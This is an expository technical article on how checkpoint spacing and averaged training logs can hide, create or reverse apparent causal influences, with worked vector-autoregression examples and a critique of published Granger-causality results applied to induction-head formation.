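# How checkpoint spacing and averaged logs affect causal inference about neural network training

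## What a training record contains and what people infer from it

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. To train the network, a program feeds it some data, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this process, often hundreds of thousands of times. Each update is called a training step, and the whole series is called a training run.

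The record of a large training run consists of a log of a few numbers, such as the error, and occasional saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Researchers infer causes from this record. For example, they conclude that a mechanism formed inside the model and gave it a new ability, or that a growing gradient destabilized the run. But the record usually skips most steps or averages over many of them, and either practice can hide an influence, create the appearance of one, or reverse its apparent direction. Statisticians have long studied both effects in other kinds of time series. Very little published work applies their results to training logs.

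The matter has become more pressing because more people want to explain how models come to behave as they do. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe models as snapshots of processes that evolve over time, and criticise most of the field for patching behaviour after training instead of asking where it came from. They want a science of training dynamics that lets people predict a model's properties before a run ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design runs that produce chosen properties. They acknowledge that prediction may require only a curve fitted to past runs, but redirecting a run requires knowing what causes its outcome. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add a safety reason: if a mechanism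 forms before the ability it supports shows in behaviour, watching the mechanism could give early warning. They note that nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, because researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and trace it back through whatever checkpoints exist.

### One training step, in order

Within a step, the code fixes what acts on what:

1. The program draws a batch, a small sample of the training data.
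2. The network computes its outputs from the current weights, and the program computes the loss, a single number for the error on the batch.
3. The program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose.
4. Many programs then clip the gradient: if its overall length, the gradient norm, exceeds a preset limit, they shrink all its entries by the same factor until it fits.
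5. The optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each change, turns the gradient into an update.
6. The new weights replace the old ones, and the next step begins.

Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, writes out the optimizer's part for AdamW, the usual choice for large language models. For every weight $\theta$ with gradient $g$ the optimizer keeps a running mean $m$ of the gradient and a running mean $v$ of its square:

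$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The hats mark a correction for $m$ and $v$ starting at zero, and the formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lee trains small networks on all 5,108 training examples at every step and without clipping, so the first and fourth items on the list do not apply to them. With Lee's settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the two means cover roughly the last 10 and 1,000 steps, so a single unusual gradient continues to affect the weights long after it occurs.

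Someone who has the weights, the two running means, the schedule of step sizes and the order of the data can compute the next step without causal inference. Lee reports that the runs repeat exactly on the same type of hardware with the same software. A log can still make the order of events slightly unclear, because it can put measurements from before and after an update in the same row. The loss and the gradient norm at a given step are computed from the weights before the update, while a program that measures the weights at the end of the step records them after it.

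People seldom ask about single weights, though. They ask about summaries, such as the loss, the gradient norm, the weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights), or a score for how well some circuit does its job. Many different settings of the weights have the same weight norm, and they can develop differently with further training. No line of the code makes the weight norm act on the loss, so the claim that one influences the other is about how summaries behave under training, and it has to be inferred. For some pairs of summaries, it doesn't make sense to ask which influences the other. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) does not call one of its measures causally prior to its probes, because both read the same stored weights. It calls the comparison a correspondence between two summaries of one record.

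### Logs, checkpoints and averages

A scalar log contains only the quantities researchers chose to compute during the run, whereas a checkpoint contains the weights, from which they can later measure quantities nobody had thought of at the time. Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage, so loss curves tend to be dense and circuit scores sparse. Lee logged accuracy and a summary of each layer at every step up to step 300 and, in the AdamW runs, every 100 steps after that up to step 150,000. By contrast, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses 22 checkpoints from each of two public Pythia models, spread over 143,000 steps.

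Numbers in a log also come in two kinds. A snapshot value $x_t$ is a quantity at a single step. An averaged value is its mean over all steps since the last report, so with a report every $k$ steps the $n$-th entry is

$$\bar{x}_n = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} x_{nk-i}.$$

Training logs often report averaged and unaveraged values side by side. The standard diagnostics listed in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) include the mean and spread of the loss and gradient norm over the reporting period, along with the total weight norm, which is not averaged. With a report every 100 steps, the losses in the mean come from about 50 steps before the weight norm measurement, on average.

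### Previous-token heads and induction heads

An example from transformers, the type of network behind most language models, shows how people use such records. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers, each containing several attention heads. At every token, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with high weight.

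*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that work as a pair. In a text that mentions "Tomas Varga" and later repeats "Tomas", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and so records at "Varga" that "Tomas" preceded it. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend from the second "Tomas" to "Varga", and raises the probability that "Varga" comes next. To find induction heads, Olsson and colleagues feed a model repeated sequences of random tokens and check whether a head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and whether it makes that token a more likely output. A head's score on such a test at one checkpoint is a snapshot value.

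In finished models, induction clearly depends on previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight of these heads from Pythia 1B, and the model's accuracy on a synthetic induction test fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing matched random heads instead left accuracy at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 1.00% to zero. The starting accuracies are very low, but the pattern fits the mechanism.

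The mechanism in the finished model does not show whether the formation of the previous-token head drove the formation of the induction head during training, or the reverse. Lee points out that when a network computes, each layer feeds only the next, but when it learns, every layer is corrected from the same output error, so a change in any layer alters the next update of all the others. A half-formed induction head therefore changes the gradient that reaches the previous-token head, and vice versa.

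Sparse checkpoints don't show whether previous-token heads form before induction heads, or by how much. In both Pythia models of *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, the previous-token score jumps from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction follows "within the same window". In a small artificial task, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) finds both kinds of head absent at step 120 and present at step 200. It describes their emergence as simultaneous, but the two checkpoints would look the same if one kind had formed 40 steps before the other. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints too coarse for this transition, so it trained a new small model and saved it every 100 steps. Researchers can measure the lead only with closely spaced checkpoints like these.

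### From prediction to cause

The standard statistical tool for such series goes back to the economist Clive Granger. X Granger-causes Y if the past of X improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past gives. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series, state it as an inequality between two error variances; the usual measure is the logarithm of their ratio:

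$$F_{X\to Y} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t})}{\operatorname{Var}(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_{\le t},\, X_{\le t})}$$

If X adds nothing, the ratio is 1 and $F$ is zero. If it cuts the error variance from 1.0 to 0.8, $F$ is about 0.22. In practice, one fits a regression of Y on its own last few values, fits another that also includes the last few values of X, and tests whether the added terms improve the prediction. A stricter version includes every other recorded series in both regressions. Transfer entropy uses entropy instead of variance, and measures how much X's past reduces the uncertainty about Y's next value once Y's own past is known.

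People have already applied such measures to training. In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers with a separate component for each of three classes. They tracked the components from one training sweep to the next and interpreted the transfer entropies between them as causal dependencies. Each sweep is a series of updates along a chain of tensors and back.

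Butler and colleagues explain that data alone cannot justify that reading, because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same statistics. The familiar case is a hidden common cause, which Olsson and colleagues raise as an objection to their own finding. They found that induction heads form in the same narrow window of training in which their models become much better at using earlier text. They suggest that both changes may happen because the model first learns to make its layers work together at that point. They add that they had data from only 15 points in time for their large models, which makes the coincidence weaker evidence.

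A less familiar trap arises when there is no randomness. In an example from Butler and colleagues,

$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1-X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1-Y_{t-1}-0.2\,X_{t-1}),$$

X acts on Y, and Y never acts on X. Yet two successive values of Y are enough to solve the right-hand equation for $X_{t-1}$, and the left-hand equation then gives $X_t$. They conclude that a test would find that Y Granger-causes X. Under the literal definition it does not, because X's own past already predicts X perfectly and Y cannot improve the prediction. A test can still produce the false finding when that prediction is imperfect, for instance because X is measured with noise. Full-batch training with AdamW, as in Lee's networks, is also deterministic after the random start.

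Another usual assumption listed in the tutorial is that causal relations stay the same over time. Training seems to violate it routinely. Lee finds that layers respond weakly to changes in one another early in training. Later they respond strongly, especially to neighbouring layers. A single coefficient for the whole run would combine the weak early responses with the strong later ones.

### What an intervention adds

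Most causal research now says that X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism*, which urges researchers to examine several checkpoints and not only the last, states that "Causal claims require interventions!" Training runs are unusually easy to intervene on because researchers can copy them. Lee copied each network at many points in training, pushed one layer of the copy over 32 updates, and trained the copy and an unpushed version under identical conditions, so that the push accounts for any difference between them. Intervening on a layer's summary still requires choosing a specific change to the weights. Lee pushed in the direction that raises the summary fastest, and a different push with the same effect on the summary might have had other consequences.

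In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened directly on the formation of induction heads, the running example here. They trained two-layer transformers on a small matching task and held chosen internal computations at their ideal values from the first step. When they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern, the loss still stalled and then dropped suddenly, much as before. When they supplied the whole first-layer computation, including the copying of the previous token, the drop became far sharper and took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. The first layer therefore affects the speed of the transition but does not fully explain the delay, and Singh and colleagues attribute the remainder to the matching and copying done by the induction head itself. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head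 could blend a token with its predecessor, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

Researchers can also intervene on the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) masked 95% of the training samples in the window where induction heads form, and the heads kept developing. This is evidence against the idea that a few special examples in that window cause the heads to form.

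### Five claims that are easy to run together

People often conflate the following claims when they write about training records, but the claims differ in how frequently one must record training to support them.

| Claim | In the running example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A was present before B | At some step the previous-token head works and the induction head does not yet | B present while A is still absent |
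| A leads B by so many steps | The previous-token score passes a threshold a stated number of steps before the induction score | A finer record with a different gap |
| A influences B, and not the reverse | Holding back the previous-token head delays the induction head; holding back the induction head changes nothing in the other | An effect of B on A, or none of A on B |
| A and B feed back on each other | Each head speeds the other's growth | An intervention on one that leaves the other as it was |
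| A has no effect on B | The induction head forms on time whatever happens to the previous-token head | Any intervention on A that shifts B |

Whether one component appears to form before another depends on the threshold for counting each as present. At step 512, the previous-token score in the Pythia models is 0.37, which some researchers might count as formed and others might not. A cause must precede its effect, but an induction head can affect the gradient before its score reaches the threshold.

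*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), a study of language models under reinforcement learning, draws a tentative causal conclusion from the order in which metrics became abnormal. The gap between the model's behaviour in the training code and in the code that generates text became abnormal before the gradient norm did. The study takes this to suggest, "to some extent", that the growing gap triggers the other abnormalities. The researchers had deliberately injected a distortion into that run, so they knew what had started the trouble, but they only observed the order in which the metrics then reacted. A more sensitive metric will react first whether or not it causes the others to change.

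Feedback is no exotic case. Many networks rescale the output of a layer to a standard size, so doubling that layer's weights changes nothing in what the network computes. It follows that the gradient stands at right angles to the weights, so that each plain gradient step lengthens them, and that longer weights have smaller gradients. Weight decay meanwhile shortens the weights. With weights $x$, gradient $g$, step size $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$,

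$$\|x_{t+1}\|^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\|x_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2,$$

which settles where $\|g\|/\|x\| \approx \sqrt{2\lambda/\eta}$. That much is derivation. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) measured the ratio in an image classifier, ResNet-50, at a constant step size and found that it does converge to a steady level; for the settings used there the formula gives about 0.045. Asking which of the two norms drives the other has no one-way answer here.

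Researchers can easily conclude by mistake that something has no effect, because a weak test and a true absence of effect can give the same result. Singh and colleagues removed induction heads one at a time from a trained model. Only the strongest head's removal visibly changed accuracy, by about one percentage point, and the other heads seemed to have no effect. But when they switched off every head in the second layer except one, some of those other heads did well on the task on their own. The strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, and the others together did about as well without it.

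## Theory: what skipping steps does to the apparent direction of influence

Measuring a quantity only at checkpoints amounts to subsampling it: keeping every $k$-th value and discarding those between. To find out what this does to the apparent direction of influence, it helps to start from a model whose true influences one has chosen oneself. The usual choice is a vector autoregression, a linear model in which each quantity depends on the past values of all quantities plus noise. With one step of memory it is

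$$x_t = A\,x_{t-1} + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of quantities at step $t$, $A_{ij}$ is the effect of quantity $j$ on quantity $i$ one step later, and $e_t$ is noise unrelated to anything before step $t$. In the examples below, the noise terms for different quantities are independent and have variance 1 unless another variance is given.

Training is not linear, and its influences change during a run, so a model this simple can't predict how a real network behaves, but it can show what a sparse record can hide. All the results below are derivations or numerical calculations from such models, not measurements on training runs.

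### The model at every k-th step

Substituting the equation into itself once gives

$$x_t = A(Ax_{t-2} + e_{t-1}) + e_t = A^2 x_{t-2} + (e_t + A e_{t-1}),$$

and doing so $k-1$ times gives

$$x_t = A^k x_{t-k} + u_t, \qquad u_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^i e_{t-i}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(u_t) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} A^i\, \Sigma\, (A^i)^{\top},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the original noise. A record of every $k$-th step therefore follows a vector autoregression too, but its coefficients are those of $A^k$. Someone who fits the record correctly, with unlimited data, will find $A^k$ and not $A$.

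Skipping steps also changes the noise. Suppose that X drives Y and that a random shock hits X at a skipped step. By the next recorded step, the shock has reached Y and part of it is still present in X. This creates same-time dependence, a correlation between two quantities within one recorded interval that their recorded pasts do not explain. Barnett and Seth (2016), in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, quote Granger's 1969 warning that, with a long enough interval, "a simple causal mechanism can appear to be a feedback mechanism". They explain that by "feedback" Granger meant same-time dependence.

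### An effect that vanishes or changes sign

Let X drive Y with strength $c$, let X keep a fraction $a$ of its value from one step to the next, and let Y keep a fraction $d$. Y has no effect on X. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} a^2 & 0 \\ c(a+d) & d^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two-step effect $c(a+d)$ is the sum of two routes. X can persist for one step and then act on Y, which contributes $ac$, or act on Y in the first step and let Y persist, which contributes $cd$. With $a = 0.5$, $d = -0.8$ and $c = 1$, the routes contribute 0.5 and −0.8, so the effect of X on Y appears to be −0.3 when it is really +1. The sign keeps alternating as the interval grows, with an apparent effect of 0.49 at three steps, −0.27 at four and 0.28 at five. If $d$ were $-a$, the apparent effect at a two-step interval would be zero.

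The negative $d$ matters here because, if both persistences are positive, the two routes always add up and skipping steps does not change the sign of the effect. A negative $d$ means that Y overshoots and swings back from one step to the next. Closely logged runs are needed to tell whether quantities in real runs alternate in this way.

Even when the lagged effect vanishes, the noises of X and Y, sampled at every second step, have covariance $ac = 0.5$, which is a correlation of about 0.28. A researcher would still see that the two quantities are related, but a correlation between simultaneous values does not show which one influences the other.

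### Loops that run backwards or disappear

Now suppose three quantities form a loop in which X drives Y, Y drives Z and Z drives X, each with strength $c$, and none depends directly on its own previous value. Over two steps, X affects Z through Y, whereas in a single step Z drives X. The other two links reverse in the same way, so in a record of every second step the loop appears to run backwards, with strength $c^2$. Over three steps, each quantity affects only itself, so a record of every third step shows no arrows between different quantities. In a record of every fourth step, the loop appears to run forwards again, with strength $c^4$.

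Skipped shocks never reach two quantities at once in this loop, so the reversed record contains no same-time dependence that would suggest missing steps. The fit would look as clean as the fit to a true loop in the other direction.

The effect is weaker if each quantity also keeps a fraction $s$ of its own value at each step. The two-step coefficient is then $2sc$ in the true direction and $c^2$ in the reversed direction, so the reversed arrows are stronger whenever $c$ exceeds $2s$. With $s = 0.2$ and $c = 0.6$, the coefficients are 0.24 forwards and 0.36 backwards. Sampling every third step gives 0.072 forwards and 0.216 backwards. At every fourth step the forward arrows are stronger again, with 0.149 forwards and 0.086 backwards.

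Many quantities in training, such as the weight norm, change only slightly from step to step, so their self-memory is close to 1. A loop with $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$ models them better. When only every 20th step is recorded, its forward coefficient is 0.141 and its reversed coefficient is 0.072. When only every 50th is recorded, they are 0.0265 and 0.0255. The reversed coefficient becomes the larger one at a spacing of around 64 steps, but by then the difference is far too small to measure. Skipping steps in a slow loop like this mostly makes all three quantities appear to influence one another equally in both directions.

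Two quantities that drive only each other can disappear from view entirely. Let X drive Y with strength $c$ and Y drive X with strength $b$, again with no memory of their own. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & b \\ c & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} bc & 0 \\ 0 & bc \end{pmatrix}.$$

When only every second step is recorded, each quantity appears to depend only on itself. X at even steps depends only on shocks to X at even steps and shocks to Y at odd steps, while Y at even steps depends only on the other shocks. The two recorded series are therefore statistically independent, and no test on them could find the connection. With $b = 0.8$, $c = 0.5$ and normally distributed noise, the record has the same distribution as one from two unconnected quantities that each keep 63% of their value per step. The step-level influences are not identifiable from the record, meaning that its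 distribution does not determine them uniquely.

Recording the same two quantities at different steps makes the connection reappear, but with a misleading direction. Suppose each row of a log pairs X at an even step with Y from the step after. Both X and Y then depend on the previous row's Y, and neither depends on the previous row's X, so Y appears to drive X with no effect in return. If each row instead pairs X with Y from the step before, X appears to drive Y. A training log that mixes values from before and after an update can mislead in the same way.

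*State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (Solo, 2015) gives an even simpler example of misaligned timing. Two series of pure noise are correlated at each moment, but neither has any lagged effect on the other. Delaying both equally doesn't change this, but delaying only one by a single step makes the undelayed series appear to influence the delayed one, because their same-time correlation becomes a lagged one.

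### The graph rule and what it assumes

The examples follow a general rule about paths. Hyttinen, Plis and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, state it for a graph in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first affects the second one step later. A quantity's memory of its own past counts as an arrow from the quantity to itself. In the corresponding graph for every $k$-th step:

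- an arrow runs from $i$ to $j$ exactly when some path of exactly $k$ arrows leads from $i$ to $j$ in the step-level graph;
- a two-headed arrow, which stands for a hidden common cause, joins $i$ and $j$ exactly when some quantity reaches both of them by paths of equal length shorter than $k$.

A path can pass through the same quantity more than once. In the two-quantity loop, the only path of length two from X leads back to X, so the connection disappears. In the one-way example, a shock hits X one step before the recorded step. It then reaches both X and Y by paths of length one, which produces the two-headed arrow.

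In an example from Hyttinen and colleagues, one quantity affects an outcome only through an intermediate quantity. At every second step, the graph also contains a direct arrow from the first quantity to the outcome. They point out that a researcher who wants to control the outcome might conclude that both quantities need an intervention, although intervening on the intermediate one is enough. In training, a direct arrow between two checkpointed quantities is therefore no evidence against an intermediate mechanism between them, even if the record includes that mechanism.

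The rule rests on several assumptions:

- The recorded quantities at one step, together with fresh noise, determine the quantities at the next, so no earlier value matters.
- No quantity affects another within the same step.
- The list of quantities includes every common cause.
- The influences stay the same over time.
- The effects along different paths never cancel exactly.

The one-way example with $d = -a$ violates the last assumption. Two paths of length two lead from X to Y, so the rule predicts an arrow from X to Y, but the paths' effects cancel and the arrow is missing.

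When each quantity depends partly on its own previous value, a path can fill spare steps by staying at one of the quantities it passes through. An arrow from X to Y then appears at spacing $k$ exactly when there is a path of $k$ or fewer arrows from X to Y. If the assumptions hold, an arrow missing from the sparse record is also missing at the level of single steps, but an arrow that is present may be direct or indirect. If no path leads from Y to X, no spacing will produce an arrow from Y to X, so skipping steps can't create feedback or reverse an influence unless the quantities already form a loop.

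This last point also holds when the influences change from step to step. The product of $k$ different matrices then replaces $A^k$, and if every one of those matrices has a zero for the effect of Y on X, so does the product. The sizes of the other coefficients depend on where in the run the interval falls.

Recovering the step-level graph from a sparse graph is harder than the reverse. Hyttinen and colleagues cite a proof by Danks and Plis that several step-level graphs generally fit the same sparse graph, even with unlimited data and a small, known sampling interval. Some methods search for all of the step-level graphs that fit.

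### Feedback from a quantity that has no effect

The assumption that only the last step matters is the one most likely to fail in training, and its failure can create feedback out of nothing. Consider a quantity with two steps of memory,

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-2} + e_t,$$

and let $y$ copy it one step later, so $y_t = x_{t-1}$. Nothing in the system depends on $y$. In a complete record $y$ doesn't help to predict $x$, because it contains nothing that the past of $x$ lacks.

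Now keep only every second step. Substituting the equation into itself gives

$$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-2} - 0.5\,x_{t-3} + e_t + e_{t-1}.$$

The record includes $x_{t-2}$ but omits $x_{t-3}$. It also includes $y_{t-2}$, which is a copy of $x_{t-3}$, so with the past of $y$ available, the only remaining error is $e_t + e_{t-1}$. The noise at each step has $5/12$ of the variance of $x$, so the error variance is $10/12$, or about 0.833, of the variance of $x$.

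Without $y$, the best prediction has to use the recorded values of $x$ alone. These follow the equation $x_t = -0.25\,x_{t-4} + w_t$, where $w$ has variance $15/16$ and a covariance of $5/24$ between successive recorded values. Part of $w$ is predictable from the past. The variance $v$ of the unpredictable part is the larger solution of

$$v + \frac{(5/24)^2}{v} = \frac{15}{16},$$

which is about 0.889. The past of $y$ therefore reduces the error variance from 0.889 to 0.833, a Granger strength of $\ln(0.889/0.833) \approx 0.064$. Adding more lags of $x$ to the regression wouldn't remove this effect, because 0.889 already makes use of the entire recorded past of $x$.

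The graph rule excludes this case because $x$ depends on a value from two steps back. One could restore the one-step form by treating the previous value of $x$ as a separate variable, but that variable would be an unrecorded cause, and $y$ is a proxy for it.

An inexact copy can also have this effect. If $y$ has independent noise with a tenth of the variance of $x$, the past of $y$ reduces the error variance from 0.889 to 0.850.

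Something similar could easily happen in training. AdamW's running means affect how the weights change, so a summary of the current weights leaves out part of what determines the summary's later values. Another logged quantity that reflects recent gradients may supply some of the missing information. If so, it will help to predict the summary at the next checkpoint, even if it has no influence on the summary. This is an inference from the form of the equations, and the size of the effect in a real run would depend on the quantities involved.

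This problem can't arise if the next value of X depends only on its current value and fresh noise. The latest recorded value of X then contains all the past information that helps predict its future, so a quantity that has no influence on X can't improve the prediction at any interval.

### Solo's forward and reverse questions

Solo studied these distortions because of a dispute in brain imaging, where the processes of interest take tens of milliseconds but a scanner records about one value per second. Solo's forward question is whether a one-way influence between two series stays one-way after subsampling. The reverse question is whether a one-way influence in the subsampled record implies one in the original series. Anyone who works with existing checkpoints faces the reverse question, which Solo considers more important and says had received no theoretical attention.

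To answer the forward question Solo distinguishes two versions of Granger causality. The *weak* version is the ordinary one. Y does not *strongly* Granger-cause X if Y adds nothing to the prediction of X even when the prediction may also use the value of Y at the very step it predicts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t},\, Y_{\le t},\, Y_{t+1}) = \operatorname{Var}(X_{t+1}\mid X_{\le t}).$$

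The strong absence of influence thus requires that there be neither a lagged effect nor any same-time dependence.

Theorem VII of the paper states that if Y does not strongly Granger-cause X at the original steps, it does not do so in the subsampled record either (part a), but that the absence of weak Granger causality is generally lost (part b). Barnett and Seth attribute the same conclusion, that only strong causality survives subsampling undistorted, to the later journal version, *State-Space Analysis of Granger-Geweke Causality Measures with Application to fMRI* (Solo, 2016).

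Part (a) is false. The one-way example with $a = 0.5$, $d = -0.8$ and $c = 1$ is a counterexample. Its noises are independent and Y has no effect on X, so the strong absence holds at single steps. When only every second step is recorded, the noises have covariance 0.5, and knowing the simultaneous value of Y reduces the error variance of X from 1.25 to about 1.16, so the strong absence no longer holds. The weak absence, which is the fragile one according to the theorem, holds in this example at every interval, because the entry of $A^k$ for the effect of Y on X remains zero.

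Even if the strong absence holds at single steps, the weak absence can also fail when steps are skipped. The noisy copy in the previous example meets Solo's conditions, since its noise is independent of the noise in $x$ and neither quantity is exactly predictable from the other. But when only every second step is recorded, the copy's past improves the prediction of $x$.

Solo's proof requires the shocks from skipped steps to be uncorrelated with later surprises in the recorded series. Solo wrongly infers this from the definition of a surprise as uncorrelated with the past. A surprise in a sparse record is uncorrelated only with the *recorded* past, which doesn't include the shocks from skipped steps. Those shocks enter the next recorded value as part of its surprise.

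Anderson, Deistler and Dufour (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Granger Causality to Errors-in-Variables, Linear Transformations and Subsampling*, had already published a counterexample to an earlier version of the claim, which Solo made in 2007. In it, the quantity that should remain unaffected follows

$$X_t = 0.5\,X_{t-1} + e_t - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,e_{t-1},$$

and a second quantity responds to the same shocks one step later. The second has neither a lagged nor a same-time effect on the first. Anderson and colleagues calculate the spectrum of the two series at every second step and show that no model with a one-way influence can produce it. Their calculation contains a slip (a constant printed as 15/8 should be 15/4), but the corrected version leads to the same conclusion. As in the copying example, the affected series has a memory that its latest value doesn't capture, here through the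 previous shock.

Only part (b) of the theorem still holds, and only as a claim about what usually happens. Subsampling can make a one-way influence look like feedback, and it generally does when the recorded value of the driving quantity doesn't capture all of that quantity's memory. This does not happen in a first-order vector autoregression of two quantities.

### Solo's numerical examples

Solo approached the reverse question by calculation. Each example is a first-order autoregression of two quantities, and the table gives the Granger strength $F$ in each direction.

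| Example and direction | Every step | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 10th | Every 30th | Every 40th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Y to X | 1.376 | 1.657 | 1.408 | 0.551 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 1: X to Y | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.287 | 0.293 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2: Y to X | 0.930 | 0.879 | 0.766 | 0.418 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 2: X to Y | 1.048 | 1.824 | 2.006 | 0.751 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 3: Y to X | 1.487 | 0.051 | 0.245 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
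| 3: X to Y | 1.685 | 0.167 | 0.638 | 0.289 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| 4: Y to X | 0.023 | 0.284 | 0.381 | 0.309 | 0.407 | 0.168 |
| 4: X to Y | 2.937 | 2.384 | 1.617 | 0.372 | 0.453 | 0.178 |

When steps are skipped, two influences of similar strength look almost one-way in example 3, and an almost one-way influence looks mutual in example 4. Solo concludes that Granger causality "cannot be reliably discerned from subsampled data". Some of the printed one-step strengths don't match the closed formula in Solo's appendix. In example 4, the formula gives 0.063 and 2.73, but the table lists 0.023 and 2.937. Recalculating both examples at every second step gives values close to the printed ones, so both patterns still appear.

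The coefficients themselves behave more regularly than the strengths. For two quantities, $A^k$ is always some multiple of $A$ plus a multiple of the identity matrix. Both cross-effects therefore grow or shrink by the same factor,

$$p_k = \frac{\lambda_1^k - \lambda_2^k}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which its basic patterns of change grow or shrink per step. In example 3 the effect of Y on X has coefficient 1.18 and the reverse effect −0.84. That ratio is the same at every interval, even where one strength is more than ten times the other. The difference in strength comes from the accumulated noise and from how well each quantity predicts itself.

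These examples don't settle whether an exactly one-way influence in the sparse record implies a one-way influence at single steps. In a first-order model of two quantities it does, because skipping steps can't remove one cross-effect without removing the other. In practice, though, a test can't tell a small effect from zero, so a researcher with a limited number of checkpoints could easily mistake example 3 for a one-way influence. With three quantities, this doesn't always hold. In the loop without self-memory, X drives Y and Y has no direct effect on X, but a perfect analysis of every second step finds the opposite.

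The factor $p_k$ also explains the more erratic rows. Example 3 has eigenvalues 0.995 and −0.7, so both cross-effects shrink to 0.295 of their original size when sampled every second step, but only to 0.78 when sampled every third. The quantities in examples 1 and 2 oscillate. In example 2, the factor is proportional to $0.95^k \sin(0.1k)$, which passes through zero between 31 and 32 steps. The strengths are therefore almost zero with sampling every 30th step and larger again with sampling every 40th, where the cross-effects have also changed sign. A longer sampling interval can thus reveal an influence that would be missed at a shorter one.

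### How the interval affects detection

Most work on subsampling has concentrated on the false influences it produces. Barnett and Seth study how well real influences can still be detected. They model brain signals in continuous time, which has no smallest step, and let influences travel with delays of various lengths. Whether an interval between recordings is long or short then depends on these delays. They also exactly solve a small model with two signals and one delayed influence between them.

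They find that the Granger strength decays exponentially once the recording interval exceeds the delay between cause and effect. During this decay there can be "black spots", intervals at which the influence is nearly undetectable, and "sweet spots", where detection is unusually good. They attribute both to resonance between the recording rate and the delay. They also find that the shortest interval is not always the best, so discarding data can sometimes improve detection. As the interval approaches zero, the strength in the recorded series approaches that of the continuous process. The strengths in Solo's oscillating examples disappear at a simpler kind of black spot, which is caused by the period of the oscillation rather than by a delay.

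A small calculation in discrete steps illustrates the decay and qualifies the advantage of longer intervals. Suppose X drives Y with strength 0.1 per step, both keep 90% of their value at each step, and the run lasts 10,000 steps. The last column of the table multiplies the strength by the number of records. As Solo notes, if there is no influence, the estimate of this product from data follows a chi-squared distribution, and its average would be about 4 for a model of this size.

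| Record kept | Coefficient of X on Y | Same-time correlation | Granger strength | Strength × records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.10 | 0 | 0.044 | 436 |
| Every 5th | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 249 |
| Every 10th | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.115 | 115 |
| Every 20th | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.044 | 22 |
| Every 50th | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Every 100th | 0.0003 | 0.39 | below 0.000001 | 0 |

The strength nearly triples when the interval grows from one step to five, because small effects accumulate. But a run of fixed length then provides only a fifth as many records, and the total evidence falls as soon as the interval exceeds one step. In this example, a longer interval would help someone who can save only a fixed number of checkpoints and is free to spread them out, but not someone deciding whether to discard values already logged.

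When only every 50th step is recorded, the evidence of direction almost disappears, while the same-time correlation reaches its maximum. Collecting more checkpoints at the same spacing would barely help. At a strength of 0.0005 per record, the researcher would need about 20,000 records, or a million steps, for strength times the number of records to reach even 10. X and Y would look strongly related throughout, but the researcher could not tell which drives the other.

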